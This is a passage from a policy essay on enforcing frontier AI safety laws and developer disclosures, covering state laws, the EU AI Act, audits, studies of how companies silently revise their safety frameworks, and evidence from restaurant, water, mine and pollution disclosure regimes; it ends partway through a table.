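Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. A developer can incur one by failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own safety framework. The act gives the public no right to sue over these violations. Employees can sue, but only over retaliation and the company's other duties towards whistleblowers.

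SB 53 does not create a power to test models. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, as in other fields, but first needs a reason to investigate. People injured by a model may still sue under ordinary law, which could force the developer to hand over documents, but only after the harm has happened.

New York and Illinois also rely on their attorneys general for enforcement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The National Law Review confirms that Illinois also allows no private lawsuits. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. Penalties for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but a developer with something expensive to hide could still treat the fine as a business cost.

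Only Illinois requires annual audits. Its act requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor with proven expertise in frontier model safety, starting in January 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

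The public will get an outsider's opinion of the company every year without waiting for an accident or a leak. But the auditor only judges whether the company complies with a framework that the company wrote itself, so a developer that sets its danger thresholds too high could pass every audit. The auditor's report would be more useful if it also had to say whether the thresholds were reasonable, though this would require agreed standards that do not yet exist.

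Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws of 2026 that prepare for AI audits. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. By the coalition's account, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for both measures.

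The federal government has chosen to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable.

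The accord therefore gives citizens no legal claim and officials no new power. It may have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer would risk such action if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, but would face much less risk if it quietly dropped both the audit and the advertisement.

Britain has expert testers in government, but they rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, evaluates frontier models, sometimes before release, under agreements with developers. No statute entitles it to access models. Several companies agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test models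 before release, but access later improved.

Under voluntary testing, a company may show an unreleased model to an institute sooner than it would to an inspector who can fine it, and the institute need not argue about whether the law covers research. But the institute's access depends on the company's continued cooperation. If the institute publishes an embarrassing result, the company may withhold its next model, and outsiders cannot tell whether that prospect influenced what the institute published.

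### Who checks the auditors and regulators

An auditor hired by the developer has a similar difficulty. Illinois requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts, but the audit fee gives them a reason to please the client. The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, as in accounting, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The case is also evidence against that view, because the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts while Enron was paying it about $52 million a year, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

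Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) compared this arrangement with a reformed one, in which auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accuracy. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

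The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. It also relied on a measurement that a second technician could repeat, and nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model that way. But many parts of an AI audit can be repeated, such as testing whether monitoring catches planted flaws. A state could collect fees from developers, choose the auditor itself and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. California's register could supply the auditors' names. However, if only three or four organisations are competent to do the work, choosing among them at random will not make them very independent of companies that are likely to hire them later.

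Regulators need checking too, and the AI Act's checks protect companies much more than citizens. Before fining a provider, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives providers further procedural rights from EU product law, which requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a decision.

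These are proper safeguards against an overbearing regulator, but citizens have more reason to fear an inactive one, and they have no equivalent protection against it. The Commission did not name the companies that received its first requests. Article 101 requires it to share information about fines with the AI Board but not to publish its decisions, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires publication for large online platforms. A case that ends in binding promises could be even less visible. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the promises a company offers and invite comments before accepting them. Article 93 contains no such step, so outsiders might never get the chance to say that a promised fix would not work.

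The courts are unlikely to help. A private person can challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns her "directly and individually". In 1963 the Court of Justice rejected a German clementine importer's challenge on this ground, because anyone could have entered the trade. A citizen who fears a frontier model shares the danger with everybody else, which weakens her case. She could complain of maladministration to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations do not bind the Commission. Americans would also find it hard to make an attorney general sue, but voters in California, New York and Illinois elect theirs, which gives them the kind of control that Lippmann thought the public could exercise.

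### What people living near a chemical plant can do

European environmental law has already dealt with much of this. The 1998 Aarhus Convention gives the public rights to information, participation in decisions and access to justice in environmental matters. The EU and the United Kingdom are parties, but the United States is not.

| Aarhus right | Someone living near a planned chemical plant | Someone worried about a frontier model in the EU | The same person in California |
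|---|---|---|---|
| Information | May request what public authorities hold without giving a reason; commercial secrecy cannot hide relevant data on emissions | May request a model report, but the Commission can usually refuse on grounds of confidentiality | May read published summaries, but not reports on incidents or internal use |
| Participation | May comment before the authority decides on a permit; the authority must take account of the comments and publish its reasons | Has no permit decision to comment on | Has no permit decision to comment on |
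| Access to justice | May challenge a refusal of information; with sufficient interest, may challenge the permit | Cannot use the public complaints tool for Articles 53 to 55, and rarely has standing in the EU courts | Cannot sue under SB 53 unless she is a protected employee |

The Convention mainly binds public authorities and reaches private companies through them, so its approach to secrecy is easy to adapt. It accepts that factories have trade secrets, but trade secrecy does not cover relevant information about emissions, because emissions enter other people's air and water. AI law could likewise protect a developer's methods but not its overall conclusion about the danger to outsiders. The Convention also requires authorities that learn of an imminent threat to immediately tell the people it may affect, if the information would help them protect themselves. California's 24-hour warning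 goes to an appropriate authority, but the act does not oblige that authority to pass it on.

Public participation is harder to transfer to frontier AI. A chemical plant needs a permit, so the public can comment on a specific proposal while the authority can still refuse it. A frontier developer needs no one's permission to release a model in the EU or the United States. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum met in November 2026 and elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement. The forum gives some organised groups a hearing, but it only advises and does not decide whether a company may release a model.

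A regulator could invite public comments on the danger thresholds in a developer's safety framework at each annual review, and require the company to answer the main objections. Consulting on every model would be slow, and several may appear in a year, while safety frameworks change less often and apply to many models. The company would not need the regulator's approval, so it could still reject good advice, but it would have to give its reasons in public.

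Access to justice could swamp a unit of 36 people with complaints, or let competitors use complaints to harass one another. The EU has faced this problem in environmental law. In 2017 the Convention's compliance committee found that the EU itself gave the public too little access to justice, and in 2021 the EU widened its "internal review" procedure. Environmental associations can ask an EU institution to reconsider an administrative act that may breach environmental law, and can go to court if the answer doesn't satisfy them. Individuals can also request a review if they show that the breach impairs their rights, or if at least 4,000 people from five or more member states support the request. A similar procedure for AI would let an association ask the Commission to reconsider closing a case against a developer, and would require the Commission to give reasons if it refused.

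## What studies of developers' published documents found

Holding a developer to its commitments has to start with the documents it has published, and several groups of researchers have now read these systematically. Some scored how much companies tell the public about their models. Others compared successive versions of the same document to see what had changed and whether the company had disclosed the changes.

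### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. For the 2025 edition, two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. This raised the average score by almost ten points, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into its reply.

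The average score was about 41, but scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. IBM earned all 34 points for describing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none of them. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose all this. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose by describing how it built it.

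Companies scored lowest on the make-up of their training data (15 per cent of the available points), how people use their models (25 per cent) and computing power (26 per cent). Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four assessed the risks before releasing a model and published the results with it. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. OpenAI published both the risk results and the safeguard evidence. It scored only 35 in total but earned 60 per cent of the points on risks and 80 per cent of those on safeguards, so a company's total is a poor guide to how much it discloses about danger.

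The drop from 58 in 2024 does not compare like with like, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, making some stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for almost any description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The effect of the change in companies is easier to estimate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, lists four new companies among the thirteen, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points, compared with 17 points for the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, while IBM and the business-software developer Writer scored higher.

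A better sign of decline is that companies cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, but in 2025 only 30 per cent did. One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to gather the information on those two companies themselves.

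There seems to be no 2026 edition of the Index yet, although Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal that year. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a narrower study by the non-profit Partnership on AI. The study reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 providers report on their models' impacts after release, and it does not update the Index's scores.

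*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same 24 indicators from the Index to 41 model releases. All 24 concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times.

A score could stay the same even when a developer stopped disclosing some information. Two successive versions of OLMo, an open-source model, both scored 17, but the later one added three disclosures and dropped three others. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, but Meta's later reports included no equivalent breakdown.

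Islam and Zaman counted an earlier disclosure towards a later model only if the company had said that it still applied, so a "loss" does not mean that a company deleted anything. They studied only models whose weights anyone can download, which leaves out Claude and the main models behind ChatGPT. Their results support the modest conclusion that companies do not reliably keep disclosing what they once disclosed.

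### How to count changes that a company does not announce

A safety framework matters more for scrutiny than a list of data sources because it states what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Twelve developers published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) considers this the most thorough assessment so far.

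Such a score describes a framework on one date. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that without a record of changes, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a website that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. The log does not show what share of all edits are unannounced.

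To measure that share, Zhu collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks, and the companies' published explanations of their revisions. He then traced 710 commitments, old and new, across twelve revisions by seven companies. A commitment is a statement that the company does something, will do it, intends to do it or may do it. Zhu called a change to a commitment *material* if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, unlike rewording that keeps the same force.

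For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. There were three possible answers:

- The change is *announced* if the reader would learn that this commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments including it, had changed in this direction.
- It is *partly announced* if the account points to the commitment or its group but does not reveal what happened to it. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which leaves the reader to find out whether the discussions became more or less frequent.
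- It is *silent* if an account exists but does not identify the change even that far.

If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes, the two rates are:

strict silent revision rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient silent revision rate = S / (A + P + S)

Suppose a revision makes 10 material changes, of which the company announces 4, partly announces 3 and omits 3. The strict rate counts both the partly announced and the omitted changes, giving 60 per cent, while the lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, giving 30 per cent. The strict rate suits readers who want to know what changed, and the lenient rate suits those who only need a hint about where to look.

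### What the revisions showed

Zhu's overall results are very close to those in this example. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64 per cent and the lenient rate was 30 per cent.

| Revision | Material changes | Length of the company's account, in words | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 56% | 15% |
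| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 291 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | None | – | – |

xAI published no account of any revision, so it has no rate and does not affect the average. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to about 71 per cent. Anthropic has published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu also left these revisions out of the average, because a redline shows every change.

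Long explanations were not much better than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, yet it left two-thirds of the changes unannounced or only partly announced. Google DeepMind did better with a 358-word account that listed six items. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to be lower when the company listed more items, but eight cases are too few to establish this.

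Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share is 70 per cent without the changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If those are counted as changes, just under half of the changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

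Companies were also vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the shares were close, at 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings. So companies usually gave some hint of a weakening, but often not enough for a reader to recognise it as one. Google DeepMind used to set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version dropped the example and the dates, and the company described its revised definitions as "sharpened".

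Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added. A company can be plain about an unwelcome change, as Meta was when it stated in its changelog that the response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but he judged two to be material, both in Meta's framework. One limited the framework to models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. It had previously also covered models that match them.

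### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in February 2026 and was the largest revision since the first version was published in 2023. Zhu counted 86 material changes: Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. The table below compares five of the old clauses with their replacements. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models.

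| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Could readers learn this from Anthropic's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause training a model as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place | It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it has a significant lead | Yes |
| Deleting models | It will delete a model's weights if it cannot secure them | No such commitment | Yes, as part of a wider group of changes |
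| When to assess a model | After a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure of the scale of training), or six months of improvements | A risk report every three to six months | Partly: it gave the new schedule but not the loss of the fourfold trigger |
| Emerging dangers | It will keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No such commitment | No |
| Security audits | It will plan audits, which it expects to include testing by renowned outside experts | A separate compliance document describes regular tests and independent reviews in more general terms | No |

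Anthropic openly explained the main change, saying it preferred to acknowledge the difficulties and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and said that some risks needed action by the whole industry.

This argument is serious because the public may be no safer if one careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, and a promise that a company does not expect to keep is worth little. But the new commitment is hard to check because it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how far ahead it is and what its competitors will soon build. To show that Anthropic had broken it, an outsider would need to know the state of several companies' unreleased models.

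The argument also hardly applies to the last two rows. Keeping a list of worrying capabilities puts a company at little disadvantage. Anthropic may have had a good reason to stop promising to keep one, but a reader of the announcement would not have known to ask for that reason.

Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause before 2026. In 2023 it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet a model's safety requirements. In 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and let its chief executive and another officer approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in the 2024 changelog.

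### How far to trust the figures

The greatest weakness of *Silent Revision* is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass through the documents. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the outcome, then decided the doubtful cases. As a check, he had the same model repeat the work three times and gave a sample of 50 items to two other Claude models.

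Those two models agreed with him almost perfectly on whether a change was material, but much less on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. For example, Zhu first coded the change concerning deletion of model weights as partly announced, because Anthropic's post had described the removal of difficult unilateral commitments without mentioning deletion. He later decided that the general description was enough, though either reading is defensible.

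Such decisions affected the lenient rate most. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The lenient figure is therefore only a rough estimate. The finding that companies are vaguer about weakenings still held after the re-examination, and it was true of seven of the eight revisions with an account.

Using only Claude models also meant that Anthropic's product helped to grade Anthropic and its competitors. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, but having a second person code the data would be a better check, and Zhu has released his data so that someone else can do this.

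The rate also depends on the unit counted. The strict rate fell to 49 per cent when Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. He did not compare AI companies with those in other industries, so his results don't show whether banks or drug makers explain their revisions any better.

### What a document cannot prove

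Studies like these show what a company wrote and when it changed the text, but not whether the company does what it wrote. The Index awards a point for publishing a whistleblower policy even if managers ignore it. Anthropic's staff may still keep the list of worrying capabilities, though the company no longer promises to. Checking what a company does would require access to its records, staff or models, and outside testers can check only some of its claims.

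In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three mistakes that lawmakers make about disclosure. They write about training data, but their argument applies more widely. One mistake, which they call the specification gap, is to require information that does not serve the law's purpose. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. California's training-data law, which xAI challenged in court, requires only a general summary, including whether the data contain copyrighted material. She could not learn from that summary whether the company used her book. She would need a way to submit the text and get a yes or no.

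The second mistake, which Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap, is to assume that companies will disclose accurately when nobody can verify their disclosures. The novelist could question the model about her book, but its failure to quote the book would prove little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. The third mistake, the impact gap, is to assume that disclosure will change what companies do or what the public understands.

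Zhu's findings are a clear case of the specification gap. When a framework changes materially, California's law requires a justification, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that describes how and why it changed. A company could meet either requirement with a thoughtful essay on its general direction, as Anthropic's account of version 3.0 largely was, and readers would still not know which promises the company had dropped.

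The revisions published since California's law took effect were no clearer than the earlier ones. Their strict rate was 67 per cent, against 60 per cent before. This comparison cannot show what effect the law had, because it covers three revisions from before the law and five from after, including a South Korean company's.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should also require an *enumeration*. The developer would list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. For version 3.0, one line would have read: "We no longer commit to keeping a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards. Weaker." The company could still explain its reasons, but it could no longer choose which changes to disclose.

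A redline would be the easiest way to comply, since any word processor can make one. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted or only partly described two of them. But a redline marks trivial edits along with important ones, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of those five changes in anything it published. Readers would be best served by both the redline and the list.

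The duty to list material changes would add little work, since a company that can write 14,000 words about a revision can also produce a table of 86 rows. It is harder to settle who decides which changes are material. California's law uses the word "material" without defining it, so a company could leave out an awkward change by calling it editorial. Zhu's six kinds of change would be a reasonable starting point for a legal definition, and publishing the redline alongside the list would let anyone check for omissions.

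Developers also have to keep old versions available. Anthropic publishes a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, with a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changes it lists. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps copies of web pages. The public should not have to depend on an archive having saved each version while it was online.

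Such lists would be useful to journalists, to groups like the Midas Project and above all to auditors of the kind Illinois will require. An auditor who sees only the current framework will treat a weakened promise as the standard, and may report full compliance in a year when the company lowered its own requirements. In Europe, the AI Office can find such cases without a new law, because companies that have signed the Code must send it each new version within five business days, and its staff can compare the texts.

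## What disclosure duties achieved in other industries

Requiring a developer to list every promise it has weakened will change nothing unless somebody reads the list and the developer cares how they react. California's AI law has applied only since January 2026, too recently to measure its effects. Restaurants, water suppliers, mines and factories have had to disclose their failings for much longer, and economists have studied whether this made them behave better.

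### The action cycle and how it breaks

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe an "action cycle" through which disclosure is supposed to work. Users must receive the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it must then notice what they did and improve. Their model case was Los Angeles County, where health inspectors began in January 1998 to give each restaurant a window card graded A for a hygiene score of 90 or more, B for the 80s and C for the 70s.

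The same example shows how the cycle can break at each step. Inspectors had scored the county's restaurants for years before 1998, but restaurants did not display the scores in their windows. If the card had listed every breach of the health code, few diners could have told a serious breach from a trivial one. A diner who understands what a C means may still eat at the restaurant because nothing else is open. The owner may lose customers and attribute the loss to something else, such as the weather, or he may know why they left but argue with the inspector instead of cleaning the kitchen.

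Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, Ho found that grading led to inflated grades in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

### Restaurant grades and the disputed fall in illness

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined three years of Los Angeles restaurant inspections with the restaurants' tax records and hospital admissions. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent where display was compulsory and by 3.9 per cent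 where it was voluntary, though restaurants in the second group may have expected display to become compulsory.

Every restaurant received a card at its first inspection after the change, which left no inspected restaurants without cards for comparison. Inspectors might also have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie therefore relied on hospital admissions, which generous scoring could not reduce, and found that admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20 per cent relative to the rest of California.

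That result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and that cases fell sharply across the region around 1998. They also found an equally large apparent benefit when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

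Ho and colleagues also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food-borne illnesses and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other was rising. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and let the two trends differ, an apparent fall of about 24 per cent became a rise of 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change.

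In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants there too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Ho and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because it would be surprising if the cards had helped counties without them as much as Los Angeles.

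Nobody in this exchange challenged the findings on scores and revenue. The cards therefore probably changed where people ate, and they may have made kitchens cleaner, but there is little evidence that fewer people fell ill. Policymakers have relied heavily on the weakest finding, the reported fall in illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since 2003, and officials or commentators cited that finding in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

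A later project in San Francisco supports the view that presentation matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent, relative to better ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

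### Water customers who cannot switch

Unlike diners choosing a restaurant, most households cannot choose who supplies their tap water. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any drinking-water standards they broke. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers originally had to mail the report to each household, while smaller ones could publish it or keep it available.

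Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to post their reports to customers reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Before the duty, a large supplier broke a standard about once every two years. The study compared large and small suppliers in a single state, so something else that affected large suppliers might explain part of the improvement.

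*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) is a national study that matched water suppliers with similar ones that faced a weaker disclosure requirement. It estimated that disclosure reduced health violations by about a third, and the improvement lasted at least four years. It found no reliable evidence that mailing the reports to households or putting them online added much.

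Researchers disagree about why suppliers improved. Bennear and Olmstead suggested that suppliers feared a political reaction from their customers. They doubted suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Baker and colleagues later found that suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income or politics, and thought learning was the most likely explanation. A third possibility is that managers dislike telling their neighbours about violations, even if the neighbours do nothing. Neither team observed what managers did.

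The figures are also open to some doubt. Federal auditors estimated that states passed on only 76 per cent of health violations correctly. Suppliers might also choose when and where to take samples to avoid finding violations. Earlier research had detected this, but Baker and colleagues could not check the paper records of more than 46,000 suppliers for it. They did check whether suppliers had used more disinfectant to kill microbes, which can create possible carcinogens, and found no evidence of this.

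### Mine-safety records that were already public

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required mining companies registered with the US financial regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up the same records on the mine-safety agency's website. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore examine what happened when existing information reached a new audience.

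After the disclosure law took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent more in mines owned by registered companies than in other mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent more. Coal mines also became less productive, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

The action cycle had failed at its first step with the old website, which ranked about 54,500th among American sites and listed records by mine, so investors had to work out which company owned each mine. Under the new law, a company that received an order about an imminent danger had to tell investors within four business days. These companies' share prices then fell by 0.41 per cent on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment.

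Congress passed the law shortly after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, so public anger might have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones. Christensen and colleagues replied that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the previous ten years, and had not diverged after a 2006 safety law that was passed after similar accidents and applied to all mines. This is a good reply, though public anger in 2010 may have had a different target than in 2006.

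### Factories that measured their own pollution

The fourth case is the most similar to frontier AI disclosure. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the reported figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools.

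Nobody tracked these toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier period to compare. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) studied oil refineries, which had reported some of the largest reductions. It found that they had become cleaner largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Equipment fitted to meet those rules can also reduce toxic releases.

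Bui also questioned the usual explanation that investors had punished polluters. Earlier studies had treated each company's share-price movement as independent evidence, although the EPA published every company's data on the same day. After correcting for this, she found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Refineries were cleaner in states that had set specific targets for reducing toxic releases, and she concluded that state and local governments were probably the users who mattered. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that nearly all the EPA's programme offices also used the inventory.

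The reported figures may also be wrong. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from EPA air monitors, which did not always show reductions similar to those reported. They also looked at the first digit of each reported figure. In many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit, 2 the next most common, and so on. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that factories were not estimating those releases accurately.

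Even honest reports can give a false impression. A factory that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical does not have to report it, so a small cut in use can remove its releases from the record. Bennear (2008) used Massachusetts data to study this distortion in *What Do We Really Know?* Errors can also make a place look more dangerous than it is. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, sent a reporter to look into an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, which turned out not to exist.

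### When companies do not publish, or citizens have to ask

All these studies concern duties that most organisations obeyed, but American sponsors of clinical trials have often ignored theirs. A 2007 law requires them to post the results of many trials on a public register, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had posted results for 41 per cent on time and 64 per cent overall. The regulator could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

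Noticing that a document is missing takes no expertise, so this failure should be easier to prevent than a misleading report. But somebody has to check for missing documents, as the AI Office did for training-data summaries, and then impose the penalty.

Under freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, users have to request the records they want. In *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka studied requests to several US federal agencies and found that businesses made most of the requests at some of them, often to learn about competitors or to resell the records. Journalists made only a small share. A general right to request records may therefore mainly benefit people who can profit from them.

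A few freedom-of-information requests can still benefit everyone. Baker and colleagues used one to get their national data on water violations. California exempts AI incident reports from such requests, so researchers can't do a similar study of AI developers there.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The four disclosure duties differ in who produced the information and whether anyone outside the company had set a standard. California's AI law most closely resembles the duty with the weakest evidence.

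| Duty | Source of the information | Outside standard | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | County hygiene code | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
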